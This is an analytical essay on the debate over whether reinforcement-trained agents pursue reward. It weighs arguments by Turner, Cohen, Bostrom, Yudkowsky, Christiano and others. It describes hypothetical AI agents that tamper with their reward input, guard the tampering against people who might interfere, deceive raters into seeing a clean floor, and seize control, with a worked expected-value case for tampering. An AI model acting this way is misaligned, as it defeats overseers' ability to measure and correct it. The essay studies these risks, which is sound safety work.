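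The two sides also have to be talking about the same agent. If one person says "the trained agent pursues reward" about a planner such as Cannell's EfficientZero, and another denies it about a small policy network that never predicts reward, both could be right. They could end their dispute by naming the system they each have in mind. Turner and Cannell's disagreement remained because they were both describing the same agent, in the same maze, with the same blueberry.

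### Replacement words that are no clearer

The elimination test can fail if the replacement words are as ambiguous as the word they replace. Someone who has banned "pursues" may talk about the agent's "motivation" or what it "values" instead, but these words can hide the same confusion. For example, Turner predicts that trained agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". Both adverbs need explaining, as does "value", even if this claim seems more exact than one about what agents pursue.

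The word "intrinsically" depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental values (ends and means), which Ngo had called blurry in humans. In simple cases, an engineer can tell them apart by breaking the connection between the means and the end. Quintin Pope gives the example of an AI that wants control of the reward button to prevent anyone from changing its values. The engineer could convince the AI that nobody will ever change its values. The AI should then lose interest in the button if it was only a means, but keep pressing it if the AI wanted reward for its own sake.

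Many cases probably fall somewhere in between. Someone may save money for decades to be safe in old age, then keep saving long after they have enough, unable to tell whether they do it from habit or because they have come to enjoy watching the total grow. Similarly, an AI that has pressed the button thousands of times for protection might press it another 300 times after that reason is gone, less and less often, and then stop. Two engineers with a complete record of those presses could still argue over whether the AI had wanted reward terminally. By Chalmers's standard, their dispute would be verbal unless they also disagreed about something else, such as what the AI would do next.

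Ngo's argument that a strong instrumental value could become a terminal one doesn't require a sharp line between the two. We can restate it without either term, as a prediction that a system that has often sought reward for some further purpose will sometimes keep seeking it when that purpose no longer applies. Turner could deny this, and he and Ngo could look for systems that would settle the disagreement.

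The word "primarily" causes a different difficulty. Suppose an agent ranks its plans by adding 0.7 for each piece of trash in the bin and 0.3 for each unit of reward. It seems to care mostly about trash. If it has to choose between binning one piece of trash and getting a reward of 1, it bins the trash, because 0.7 is more than 0.3. But if the reward is 10, it takes the reward, which adds 3 to the plan's score. It switches when the reward exceeds about 2.3.

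The weights don't show which value is primary, because they depend on the units. If an engineer measured reward in units of ten, its weight would be 3, more than four times the weight on trash, but the agent would make exactly the same choices. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires the agent to choose reward *reliably*, but this agent's choice depends on how much reward and how much trash are available. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether it is a reward optimizer, even though both had correctly predicted everything it did.

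The dispute over "the trained agent pursues reward" is therefore what Chalmers calls partly verbal. The parties disagree about what agents will do, and they might also disagree about which behaviour would count as pursuing reward. They can reduce the verbal part by continuing to ban words until they have only a list of choices, described by how much reward and how much of the task are involved, what the agent knows, and whether getting the reward would serve some other purpose.

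Someone might object that the list is incomplete because two agents could make the same choices and run the same computations but still value different things. This objection treats "value" as a basic concept that can't be explained in terms of choices and computations. Turner and Cannell's disagreement doesn't require that assumption, because an engineer who understood their agent's network well enough could in principle settle it.

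The method can also fail because people haven't thought hard enough to find a remaining disagreement. Chalmers calls elimination a heuristic and says it can't be wholly mechanical, since to judge the replacement sentence the parties need some prior sense of which disputes are verbal. People have argued for more than three years without finding a real difference between van Merwijk's two sentences, which makes it less likely that one exists but doesn't rule it out.

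### When a verbal dispute matters

Even if the dispute about "objective" is verbal, it can still have a point. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people argue about how they should use a word by using it in competing ways, usually without saying that they are doing so.

Plunkett and Sundell discuss an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, while disowning its stereotypes. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals who, like him, use the word "good" for general praise. They apply it to people who collect many scalps, while he applies it to the meek and gentle. Hare thought they plainly disagree and concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. The missionary and the islanders could mean different things and still disagree,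 because each side is arguing for its own use of a word that the whole community relies on to decide what to praise.

When Turner tells someone who already understands policy gradients that reward is not an objective, he can be understood as doing the same sort of thing. On this reading, he is using "objective" narrowly because he thinks everyone should, not informing them about the algorithm. This is a kinder interpretation than his cake comparison invites, and it fits his complaint that the word is the wrong way to communicate the concept.

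Chalmers also accepts that a dispute about words can matter, and he places such disputes under what Charles Peirce called the ethics of terminology. He says that the accepted meaning of a word affects which questions people can easily raise and which inferences come naturally to them, though ideal reasoners might be immune. He thinks the argument about Pluto makes most sense as one about how scientists and the public should use "planet". Viktoria Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, likewise argues that there is no strict logical relation between a dispute's being merely verbal and its lacking substance.

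But Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two editors could negotiate over whether to write "objective" or "objective function" just to keep a glossary consistent. Turner's negotiation matters more than theirs only if the choice of word affects something people care about. He thinks it does, because calling reward a goal leads people to expect trained systems to pursue it and so to worry about the wrong dangers.

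The claim that calling reward an "objective" leads people to think trained systems pursue it is about cause and effect, so the philosophical tests can't establish it. The testimony is mixed. Turner and Ringer both reported having made the mistake, while van Merwijk had used the old vocabulary without being misled. Showing that people who say "objective" make the mistake more often wouldn't be enough either, because someone who already believes that trained systems pursue reward will naturally choose goal words.

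An experiment could test whether the word "objective" leads readers to infer that the trash robot will seek reward. Researchers could write two accounts of the robot's training, identical except that one calls reward the robot's objective and the other calls it a signal that scales the updates. They would give each reader one account at random and ask whether the robot will press the button when it can finally reach it, and why. If 60 out of 100 readers of the "objective" version said that it will press the button because it was built to get reward, and 30 out of 100 readers of the other version said so, that would be good evidence that the word causes the inference. If the figures were 60 and 58, Turner would have to look for another cause, perhaps readers' existing beliefs about intelligent machines.

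The researchers would also have to count mistakes in the other direction, like the one Ringer made after he changed his vocabulary. If readers of the "signal" version tended to conclude that the robot could not possibly care about the button, the new wording would have replaced one bad inference with another.

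## Risk arguments said to depend on the word "reward"

Turner supports his claim that the wording did harm with published arguments, not an experiment. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he revived a complaint from *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1970s memo by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott thought that a programmer who calls a loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be demonstrated. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

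Turner listed modern equivalents in *Dreams of AI alignment*. He wrote that "reward" implies something attractive to the decision-maker, and that "agent" implies volition, although engineers often use the word only because they trained the system by reinforcement. He thought that people who say AIs "are incentivized to" do something have the causality backwards, since reward changes the AI and the AI probably won't pursue the reward. He conceded that some of these terms are useful, but said that much of the case for accidental AI catastrophe comes down to "a set of subtle word games".

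Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment* that most of the relevant people agree the terms are suggestive. He did not think this was much evidence that the arguments for risk depend on them. Turner answered that he believed this stronger claim but had not meant the essay to support it.

One way to check the stronger claim is to replace "reward" with "reinforcement signal" in a particular argument and see whether any step then lacks support. This applies the elimination test to an argument instead of a dispute. A gap doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because the author may have filled it elsewhere or may be able to fill it.

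Greenblatt and Turner disagreed about whether Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario, in which a system trained on human ratings eventually takes control from its raters, depends on the word "reward". Turner thought that without the word it would be harder to justify favouring particular guesses about the system's long-term goals. Greenblatt thought Cotra could write "thing that resulted in reinforcement" throughout and her argument would be just as good. Cotra had acknowledged that "maximize reward" is ambiguous and argued that a takeover would bring the most reward under most interpretations. Greenblatt granted that the word might make her argument seem stronger than it is, and he found one of her possibilities, an AI that cares about a number in a datacenter, very unlikely.

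Greenblatt and Turner made nearly the same substitution and disagreed about the result. The substitution leaves unclear whether the system will pursue its raters' approval, the recorded score or finished tasks, all of which occurred together in training. Greenblatt thought the argument held for a broad range of these possible goals. Turner thought the word "reward" had made some of them look more natural than the rest. Substitution can show where an argument needs a premise, but people can still disagree about whether the premise is true.

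### Bostrom's constant goal

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticized a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, Bostrom considered whether reinforcement learning could teach an AI good values. He described algorithms that gradually build an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that gets better at judging board positions. He argued that such a program only improves its estimates of how useful each position is and doesn't acquire new final values. If a reinforcement learning agent has a final goal at all, he wrote, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". Since reward consists of "specially designated percepts" from the environment, he concluded that wireheading was likely in any such agent whose world model was good enough to suggest it.

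With the new term, Bostrom's sentence becomes "the agent's final goal is to maximize its future reinforcement signal", and a reader will want to know why the agent would have that goal. Bostrom had an answer, because he described a program that always picks the move with the highest estimated future reward, and such a program compares its options by reward. A commenter defended Bostrom on this point and complained that Turner had responded with facts about policy gradients.

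Someone else replied that many reinforcement learning algorithms use reward to scale their updates, going back at least to the REINFORCE paper of 1992. Bostrom's defender pointed out that the later methods instead scale their updates by an estimate of how an action will affect total future reward, and saw these methods as attempts to maximize that total more consistently. That fairly describes what their designers want, but an algorithm can use such an estimate during training and still produce a policy that never uses one.

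Bostrom's argument also requires the agent's reward estimates to account for the button. Suppose a version of the trash robot estimates the reward for each available action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It has learned to estimate 1 for binning trash and 0 for leaving it. In the office, part of its network correctly represents that pressing the button would send a 10 to the training computer. But the part that estimates reward has learned only from trash, and it estimates 0 for the button. The robot will keep binning trash, and will press the button only if the information in the other part of its network changes that estimate. Bostrom's condition that the world model must "suggest" wireheading might include this requirement, but a reader could easily take it to mean only that the system represents how the button works.

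With these premises added, the argument holds for agents that choose actions by predicted reward and whose predictions cover the machinery that delivers that reward. It does not hold for every reinforcement learning agent with a good enough world model, because a policy network may have such a model without using predicted reward to choose its actions.

Turner's other, practical objection was that Bostrom had used the argument to dismiss reinforcement learning as a way to build useful and aligned systems. Turner considered reinforcement learning the best tool people now have for aligning them. Bostrom's defender thought this compared different things, because Bostrom had described letting a system act on its own in the world and collect reward from it, not having people rate a chatbot's answers.

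### The conditional in Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022, the month before Turner's essay. In 2025, Turner cited it as an example of prominent thinkers confidently predicting disaster on the grounds that trained systems would optimize reward. He said they seemed to assume this was true by the definition of reinforcement learning. He recalled that the post was the most upvoted in LessWrong's history and that nobody else had challenged the argument.

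The entry that best fits Turner's description concerns reward signals that people generate. Yudkowsky argued that such a signal does not reliably show whether the AI did what people wanted, because the AI could also produce a high signal by deceiving or replacing them. He added that even if the AI came to want exactly the states of the world where the signal is high, it would kill everyone by strongly optimizing for those states.

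This argument still works if "reward" is replaced with "reinforcement signal". The first part is about what the signal measures. If a person presses the button whenever the floor looks clean, the robot gets the same signal for hiding trash under the rug as for putting it in the bin, whatever the robot wants. The second part begins with "even if", so it doesn't assert that the AI will want a high signal.

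In another entry, Yudkowsky rejected the assumption Turner attributed to him. He wrote that training an AI hard on an exact loss function, a penalty that training tries to reduce, does not by itself give the AI an internal representation of that loss that it keeps pursuing in new environments. His example, which Turner would also use, was that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness. He was pessimistic partly because he believed nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into a system.

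Yudkowsky therefore did not make the argument from definition in this list. Turner could still object to Yudkowsky's phrase "showing" an agent a reward signal, which is accurate for an agent that perceives its reward but not for the trash robot. Someone who read only that entry might get the wrong picture of training. But Turner said that Yudkowsky made the argument from definition in the list, and he seems to have read a stronger claim into it than Yudkowsky made, as with *Reward is Enough*.

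### Cohen's six assumptions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, contains the most explicit of the disputed arguments. Cohen explained its main thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and an AI receives it as reward. The designers hope that the AI will learn which actions make the world better.

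The AI's experience fits more than one hypothesis. Its reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, but the AI could make them differ by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Cohen restated the paper's assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly plainer words, they are:

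1. A sufficiently advanced agent will generate hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably won't have a large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical machinery that delivers reward, compared with the goal its designers intended.
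4. An experiment to separate these hypotheses costs little according to both of them.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

As an invented example of how the first four assumptions work together, suppose the box displays 0.6 and the AI expects to act for another 1,000 steps. It thinks there is only a 1% chance that reward depends on what the camera sees. If it does, the paper will raise the AI's reward by 0.4 on every remaining step, for a total of 400. If it doesn't, the AI loses 0.1 in wasted effort. The expected gain is 0.01 × 400, or 4, which is much more than the AI could lose, so the experiment is worth trying. Once the paper produces a reward of 1, the AI knows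 that reward depends on what the camera sees. It then has reason to protect the paper and the camera from anyone who might interfere, and the last two assumptions imply that it would succeed.

An AI that cares about only one more step would expect to gain just 0.004 and wouldn't run the experiment, so Cohen recommends short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem. He also grants that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably be strongly biased toward thinking that reward comes from winning at chess, which would break the third assumption. But he thinks economically useful agents will usually have to model the real world, where they can form hypotheses about the machinery too.

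### The premise in the description of the agent

Every step of the camera calculation compares plans by predicted reward. In the new vocabulary, the AI chooses the plan it expects to bring the largest reinforcement signal. This premise comes from Cohen's description of the agent, which plans over the long term toward a goal and treats reward as information about what that goal is. None of the six assumptions states it directly.

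Cohen thought the first assumption covered part of the gap, because an agent that forms hypotheses about its environment must also form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. In the comments on his essay, he said he regretted not making this clear when he wrote the assumption. It was among the assumptions he was most confident about. Even in deliberately optimistic estimates, he gave only a 10% chance that it would fail for as many as 5% of extremely advanced agents.

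A commenter there agreed that advanced agents would form such hypotheses, but said the dispute was about what would drive the agents. The commenter gave the example of a monk who correctly suspects that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and refuses them because they would change what he seeks. Similarly, Turner's raspberry agent knows about the blueberry and stays out of the maze.

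Cohen answered that an agent's deeper reason for maximizing reward doesn't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to get in. This is a good reply to the objection that the AI wants reward only as a means to something else, but it doesn't address the case of the monk, who never tries the narcotics.

In his better argument, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to notice what produces reward in the early plays of a game and use this in the later ones. An agent that performs strongly on a wide range of such tasks must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen expected such an agent to try the same strategy in other settings and find that it works there too.

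The first half is persuasive for an agent that sees its reward while it plays. The trash robot's policy doesn't see its reward, so it could not play these games well in the way Cohen describes. The second half is a prediction about how a skill will carry over to new settings, and could be wrong. Another commenter observed that human players who want a high score usually don't want to get it by cheating. Such players behave like reward maximizers only if "reward" means the score they would have received without cheating.

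Cohen also uses "reward maximization" more broadly than Turner does. In the Hear This Idea interview, he considered an assistant that hears "perfect, that's great" when it has done well and learns to pursue hearing those words. He would still call this reward maximization, with a very strong bias about where reward comes from, though he understood why the language might feel awkward. Turner might not call this assistant a reward optimizer, because it might choose praise without reward over reward without praise. Cohen would still consider it dangerous, because it pursues something it observes and so has an incentive to interfere with its microphone.

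Much of Cohen's argument could still apply even if Turner's prediction about trained agents is true. The argument requires an agent that keeps learning about its goal from observations it can tamper with. Cohen said that reward is only one kind of goal information, and that the same problem arises when the agent is shown how a person chooses to act. Since his argument also works without a reward signal, it can't depend entirely on the connotations of "reward".

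Cohen's argument does depend on the agent being able to run the experiment. He later noticed that an agent that no longer sees its reward, and knows this, can't test whether the reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Its best plan would be a compromise in which it puts a 1 in front of the camera and also tries to raise the number on the box. Cohen called this a missing assumption, but added that the case technically violates the fourth assumption, since an impossible experiment has an infinite cost. The exception could be large, because engineers can delete the reward function after training. Cohen expected few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

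Cohen's argument holds if its assumptions are made explicit and include the premise that the agent chooses its plans by what it learns about reward or some similar observation. That leaves open whether the outcome would be as bad as he thinks. In his essay he put the chance of catastrophe at 39% or more. The commenter who described the monk could follow the argument as far as agents interfering with their reward, but couldn't see how the "catastrophic consequences" followed from the six assumptions alone.

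### Bengio's slide

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used Cohen's paper in a talk at an alignment workshop. According to Turner, who was in the audience, Bengio claimed on one slide that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward, and cited the paper on the next. Turner challenged him during questions, and Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. They talked afterwards and Turner sent him *Reward is not the optimization target*, but Bengio disagreed with that as well. Turner found this especially worrying because Bengio influences AI policy.

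A reader of this account suggested that Bengio and Turner had been talking about different things. On that reading, in Ngo's terms, Bengio was describing the algorithm's target and Turner was describing the policy's, so they could both have been right.

Turner was fairly sure that this was wrong. He remembered Bengio confidently describing what trained policies would do by default in situations outside their training. He also said that Bengio later seemed to clarify or retreat from the claim in a way that did not fit the slides, and that this left Turner confused about Bengio's overall position. Turner's recollection is reasonable evidence that the talk was about trained systems, but weaker evidence about why Bengio believed the claim. In 2025 Turner was still citing Bengio as someone who said that reinforcement learning leads to reward maximizers by definition.

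If Bengio did argue from the definition, his argument fails. Reinforcement learning by definition trains agents with a reinforcement signal, but it doesn't follow that the trained agents will try to maximize that signal in new situations. His citation of Cohen's paper, however, suggests that he had more than a definition in mind. If so, his argument has the same gap as Cohen's, and it could be filled in the same ways.

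Bengio's later writing is closer to Cohen's version. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 policy article in *Science* that he wrote with Cohen and three other researchers, argues that if developers give an advanced system the objective of maximizing its reward and at some point withhold reward from it, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. The premise that the system has this objective is now explicit. It is true of a planner that engineers build to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. For a network trained by policy gradients, someone still has to show that training gives it that objective.

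### Whether the word caused the mistake

Only the argument from definition fails outright, and it is doubtful that any of these four authors relied on it much. Bostrom's and Cohen's arguments still hold for particular kinds of agent, Bengio's probably holds if and only if Cohen's does, and Yudkowsky explicitly denied the premise that Turner attributed to him. These examples give little support to the claim that much of the case for AI risk depends on word games.

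Turner could still be right that the word "reward" makes people less careful. His best evidence is that he made the mistake himself despite having a doctorate. But the same education may have taught him to think that way regardless of the vocabulary.

His best-known paper from that period, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, contains theorems about optimal policies, which are policies that get the most reward possible under a given reward function. Someone who spends years proving things about such policies might well come to expect trained systems to resemble them, and would probably do so even if the textbooks had called reward a "reinforcement signal".

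AIXI is an even clearer example. Hutter, one of Cohen's co-authors, devised this theoretical agent as a model of the most intelligent behaviour possible. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, starts by giving simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the world. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

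Here π is a plan, ν is a possible environment, and w is the weight the agent currently gives to that environment. V is the total future reward the agent would expect if it followed the plan in that environment. The camera calculation is a version of this formula with only two environments. AIXI uses reward to choose a plan, whereas in the policy gradient formula an algorithm uses reward to change the policy. Someone who learned about reinforcement learning agents from AIXI would say that they maximize reward, which is true of AIXI.

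Cohen worked in this tradition. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote with Hutter and another researcher, claims that reinforcement learning could produce a generally intelligent agent "insofar as the RL algorithm is able to maximize expected reward". The paper then warns that an agent that took over the world could control its own reward. Given that condition, the warning doesn't depend on a double meaning of "reward". Whether real training methods produce agents that meet the condition is an open question, and changing the vocabulary wouldn't answer it.

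A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* recalled how people reasoned in 2017 and 2018. Since 2016, the commenter had heard people describe policy gradients as giving more weight to high-reward trajectories, and doubted that doctoral students who had written the algorithms themselves could have missed this. They made the mistake anyway, for reasons the commenter remembered hearing. Some wanted to understand ideal agents first because ideal agents are easier to reason about. Others expected powerful future systems to be closer to optimal than existing ones. The most celebrated systems of the time, such as AlphaGo, also had a component that searched for actions with high estimated value, so it was natural to imagine that more advanced AI would too.

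If this account is accurate, knowing what reward does in an update was not enough to prevent the mistake. That counts against Turner's remedy as well as his diagnosis, because his main proposal was to describe reward by its effect on the network. The commenter did think that words played some part, since people find it hard to distinguish "optimizing for", "optimized for" and "optimal for" in ordinary conversation. But that confusion comes from the word "optimize", so it would remain if a critic replaced "reward" with "reinforcement signal" but still said that agents are "optimized for the reinforcement signal".

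Beliefs about AI can also determine which words people find acceptable. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* suggested that optimists will think names such as "agent" lead people to a false conclusion, while pessimists will think they suggest useful metaphors. Turner denied concluding that people were confused merely because he disliked their words, but we can't tell from his examples whether the words led to the beliefs or the beliefs led to the words.

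### How a premise gets lost

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that risk arguments come to depend on suggestive names when people shorten them. One commenter who liked Cotra's scenario thought this often happens to detailed arguments as people pass them on. Something similar has happened to Cohen's argument, which began with a magic box and six assumptions. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter told a general audience that reinforcement learning gives software a reward and "lets the software figure out how to maximise the reward".

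If that sentence used "reinforcement signal" instead of "reward", a reader might ask why the software would try to maximise it. "Reward" makes readers less likely to ask, because people usually want rewards. The paper's conclusion does not depend on the word, since the paper gives a longer argument for it. But the word may help readers accept the conclusion without noticing which premise they have also accepted. Bengio's slide, as Turner described it, may have contained an even shorter version of the argument.

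This suggests checking the argument whenever someone draws a conclusion, rather than correcting the word every time it appears. A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* recommended this approach. The commenter was confident that they meant something unobjectionable by "the purpose of RL is to maximise reward", and did not want to have to watch their wording when talking to Turner. If the phrase leads someone to a false conclusion, a critic should be able to spell out what it means and point to the bad step.

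Unpacking everything is hard work, though. Another participant kept both a charitable and a literal interpretation in mind, and found this almost impossible when tired. Someone else preferred to ask for an example and follow the argument through it. An example would quickly show whether Turner and Bostrom's defender were discussing different machines, whereas they could both accept a longer definition without noticing that they were.

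### Words as training data

By 2025 Turner had also proposed that the wording could cause harm even if it misled no researchers. Language models learn from human-written text, which includes many statements that intelligent AIs always try to get reward. Turner suggested that a model might learn this stereotype, come to see itself as an intelligent AI, and so try to get reward. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment, and it was one of the reasons he gave for thinking reward optimization was more likely than he had thought in 2022.

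In this case, the statement "AIs seek reward" could be unjustified when people write it and become true of a later system because they wrote it. Correcting the researchers' reasoning wouldn't be enough to prevent that, since their old essays would still be in the training data. Even an essay denying that AIs want reward might contribute to the problem, because it exposes the model to the idea.

Researchers could test Turner's hypothesis fairly directly by training two similar language models, one on ordinary text and the other on text with every discussion of AI removed, and then giving both the same reinforcement training. If only the model that had read about AI then tampered with its reward, the stereotype would be a plausible cause. If both did so equally often, the cause would have to be the training itself or something else the models shared.

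## Critics who say the claim is substantive and false

Some of Turner's best-informed critics thought his empirical claim, that trained agents won't pursue reward, was wrong. If people who understand policy gradients still expect agents to pursue reward, the claim is neither obvious nor empty.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, accepted part of the essay. He doubted that trained policies are pure optimizers of anything, and he agreed that gradient descent doesn't find the best possible policy. But he couldn't see why either point should make reward optimizers unlikely. He thought it unreasonable of Turner to say there was no strong reason to pay attention to them.

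### The selection argument

Christiano considered a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, which could follow either the rule "do the task" or the rule "do whatever I expect to bring reward". When the two rules lead to different actions, the second tends to earn more reward. Gradient descent changes the network in directions that raise expected reward, so Christiano usually expects it to favour the second rule over time.

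Suppose a person gives the trash robot a reward of 1 whenever the floor looks clean. In 95 runs out of 100, the robot gets the reward by binning all the trash. In the other five, some trash is under the sofa, where the person can't see it, and a robot that fetches it runs out of time to clear the rest of the room. A policy that tries to bin all the trash averages a reward of 0.95, while one that does whatever it expects to bring reward averages 1.

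Suppose the network starts by following the reward rule in 1% of its runs and the task rule in the rest. With the earlier update rule, a learning rate of 1, and chance averaged out, training takes about 1,100 updates to raise that 1% to 50%. An advantage of only 0.05 is enough because every update pushes in the same direction. If the network instead starts by following the reward rule in one run in a million, reaching 50% takes about 10 million updates. We can infer the direction of the change from Christiano's argument, but its speed depends on how often the network already follows the reward rule.

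### The evolution objection

Turner replied that "we select for X, so we get an agent that pursues X" is not a valid inference. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they pass on, including through relatives), but it did not produce organisms that pursue fitness. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner concluded that the selection argument would be too weak on its own even if training did produce reward optimizers.

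Christiano thought people come closer to pursuing fitness than this implies. He said they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expected further selection to strengthen it. He also gave little weight to the fact that people don't pursue their brains' reward signals, because he thought brains do much more than reinforcement learning.

The evolution example refutes the claim that selection for reward *must* produce reward optimizers. But Christiano had said only that such selection was a strong reason to expect them, and that this wasn't a theorem. One counterexample doesn't refute that, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the claim that smoking causes disease. The two cases also differ in a way that favours Christiano. People have had the concept of genetic fitness for only a few generations, so evolution had little chance to connect it to their decisions, whereas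 a language model that has read about reinforcement learning has the concept of reward before its reward training begins.

Turner also objected when Christiano called a policy's better score a "mechanistic" explanation of why gradient descent would learn it. For Turner, a mechanistic explanation describes the chain of causes by which something happens, and the score explains only why it should happen. One sceptic of selection reasoning gave the example of a wolf with a sniper rifle, which would have an enormous advantage over other wolves but which no series of mutations would produce.

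Christiano also gave the example of GPT-3, an early large language model that started training with no thoughts about the meanings of words. He asked how it ever began to think about meaning if gradient descent can only strengthen thoughts that a network already has. Turner first answered that a language model's training supplies an exact direction toward the right word, whereas reinforcement learning has to work from whatever the agent tried. He later said that he had dropped "antecedent computations" from the essay for reasons like Christiano's. The selection argument therefore changed Turner's account of the mechanism, but not his prediction.

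### Everything that accompanies reward

Turner's more specific objection was that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally strongly for pursuing reward, pursuing the goal and pursuing red objects.

The commenter cfoster0 restated this as a problem of identifiability, meaning that we can't tell from the evidence which of several explanations is true. Many kinds of thinking earn the same reward in training. Someone who expects a trained agent to choose reward over its task therefore needs a reason besides the reward the agent earned.

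Christiano replied that reward and the task almost never match exactly. Designers would have to go to extraordinary lengths to provide a perfect reward signal, and he said that if Turner's whole essay depended on one, Turner should have mentioned it. Another commenter said that an agent might well learn the task if reward and the task differ only when the AI seizes complete control of the reward. But the commenter argued that an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like, and training then keeps pushing it away from the task.

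Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain might implement reinforcement learning, gave two reasons why even this might not settle the matter. Training methods often include penalties that favour some policies over others, and these could outweigh a small difference in reward. An agent that learned early on to want to do the task might also become capable enough to avoid situations where doing the task and getting the most reward require different actions, much as Turner's raspberry agent stays out of the maze. Still, Byrnes said he would have written that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward, whereas Turner wrote that it won't.

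Christiano's rejoinder is stronger against the designers' intended goal than against some other alternatives to reward. The robot with the sofa earns less by pursuing a clean room than by pursuing reward. But it would earn just as much by pursuing a floor that looks clean to the person with the button, without caring about the button or the number. Each imperfection in the reward rules out some goals, but not a goal that matches the imperfection. A robot that wanted the floor to look clean would not be a reward optimizer, though it would still deceive people, so the distinction may be little comfort to anyone worried about safety.

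Alternatives to pursuing reward become less plausible as training gets more varied. An agent that has to tidy rooms, solve mazes and write sonnets could learn a separate aim for each, or learn to ask what will bring reward. Turner acknowledged in the essay that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward in every task, but each specialized aim only in its own setting. He added that such a curriculum selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That is true of their scores on familiar tasks, but on a new kind of task, asking what will bring reward may already be useful and the specialized aims may not be.

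### Wei Dai's story

Turner wrote in the essay that he knew of no tight mechanistic story in which AIs come to optimize primarily for reward, and that he would love to hear one. Wei Dai offered one in the comments. In his story, the designers give the agent its reward as an input. If the agent has developed curiosity, it wonders what this number is and notices that the number changes with its behaviour. Later, when it has learned to explore or to philosophize, it asks itself whether it should try to increase the number. It may answer that this would be bad. But a small change to the network would make it answer "good", which would raise expected reward, so training pushes the network that way.

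Dai thought this was likely enough to deserve attention, though not guaranteed. He also wondered how anyone could find such a story without first paying attention to the hypothesis. Turner agreed that he had exaggerated on that point and said he would edit the essay.

Quintin Pope objected to the last step. He said the algorithm cannot account for what would happen if the agent answered "good", so there is no gradient toward that answer unless the agent explores in that direction. Another commenter doubted this, because gradient descent adjusts every weight that affected the chosen action, and one of those weights might determine how much the agent cares about reward.

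A small calculation supports the commenter. Suppose the trash robot's network already predicts the reward of each action, 1 for binning the trash and 0 for leaving it. The logit for an action is a habit plus the predicted reward multiplied by a weight, *w*. The habits and *w* all start at 0, so the predictions have no influence and the robot bins the trash half the time. When it bins the trash and receives 1, the update raises the habit of binning to 0.5. It also raises *w* to 0.5, because a higher *w* would have made the successful action more probable, so the robot's predictions of reward now influence its actions for the first time.

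If the robot then reaches the office and correctly predicts a reward of 10 for the button, the prediction adds 5 to the button's logit, compared with a total of 1 for binning trash, so the robot presses the button with a probability of about 0.98. Pope is right that the algorithm can't directly reinforce an action the robot has never tried, but it can reinforce a way of choosing actions that may favour an untried one.

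Turner also replied that the agent's earlier habits may keep training from strengthening such a weight much. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees gets no push toward grabbing them for the reward. If the trash robot's habit already gives binning a probability of 0.99, its next success raises *w* by only 0.01. In this simple model, though, the habit only delays the change. After a little over 100 more successes, *w* is large enough that the predicted reward of 10 makes the button more attractive than the trash.

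The calculation generously assumes that the network already predicts reward, even for a button it has never touched, and that these predictions already influence its choices. Turner said that starting with such a network assumes "the whole ball game away". He mostly expected a new network to lack this structure. If the structure was present, he expected training to reinforce it until it had a substantial influence, though he was very uncertain. On this point, he and his critics are closer than their general statements suggest. They still disagree about what a network contains when reward training starts, and Turner had not tried to analyze pretrained language models.

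### gwern's objection

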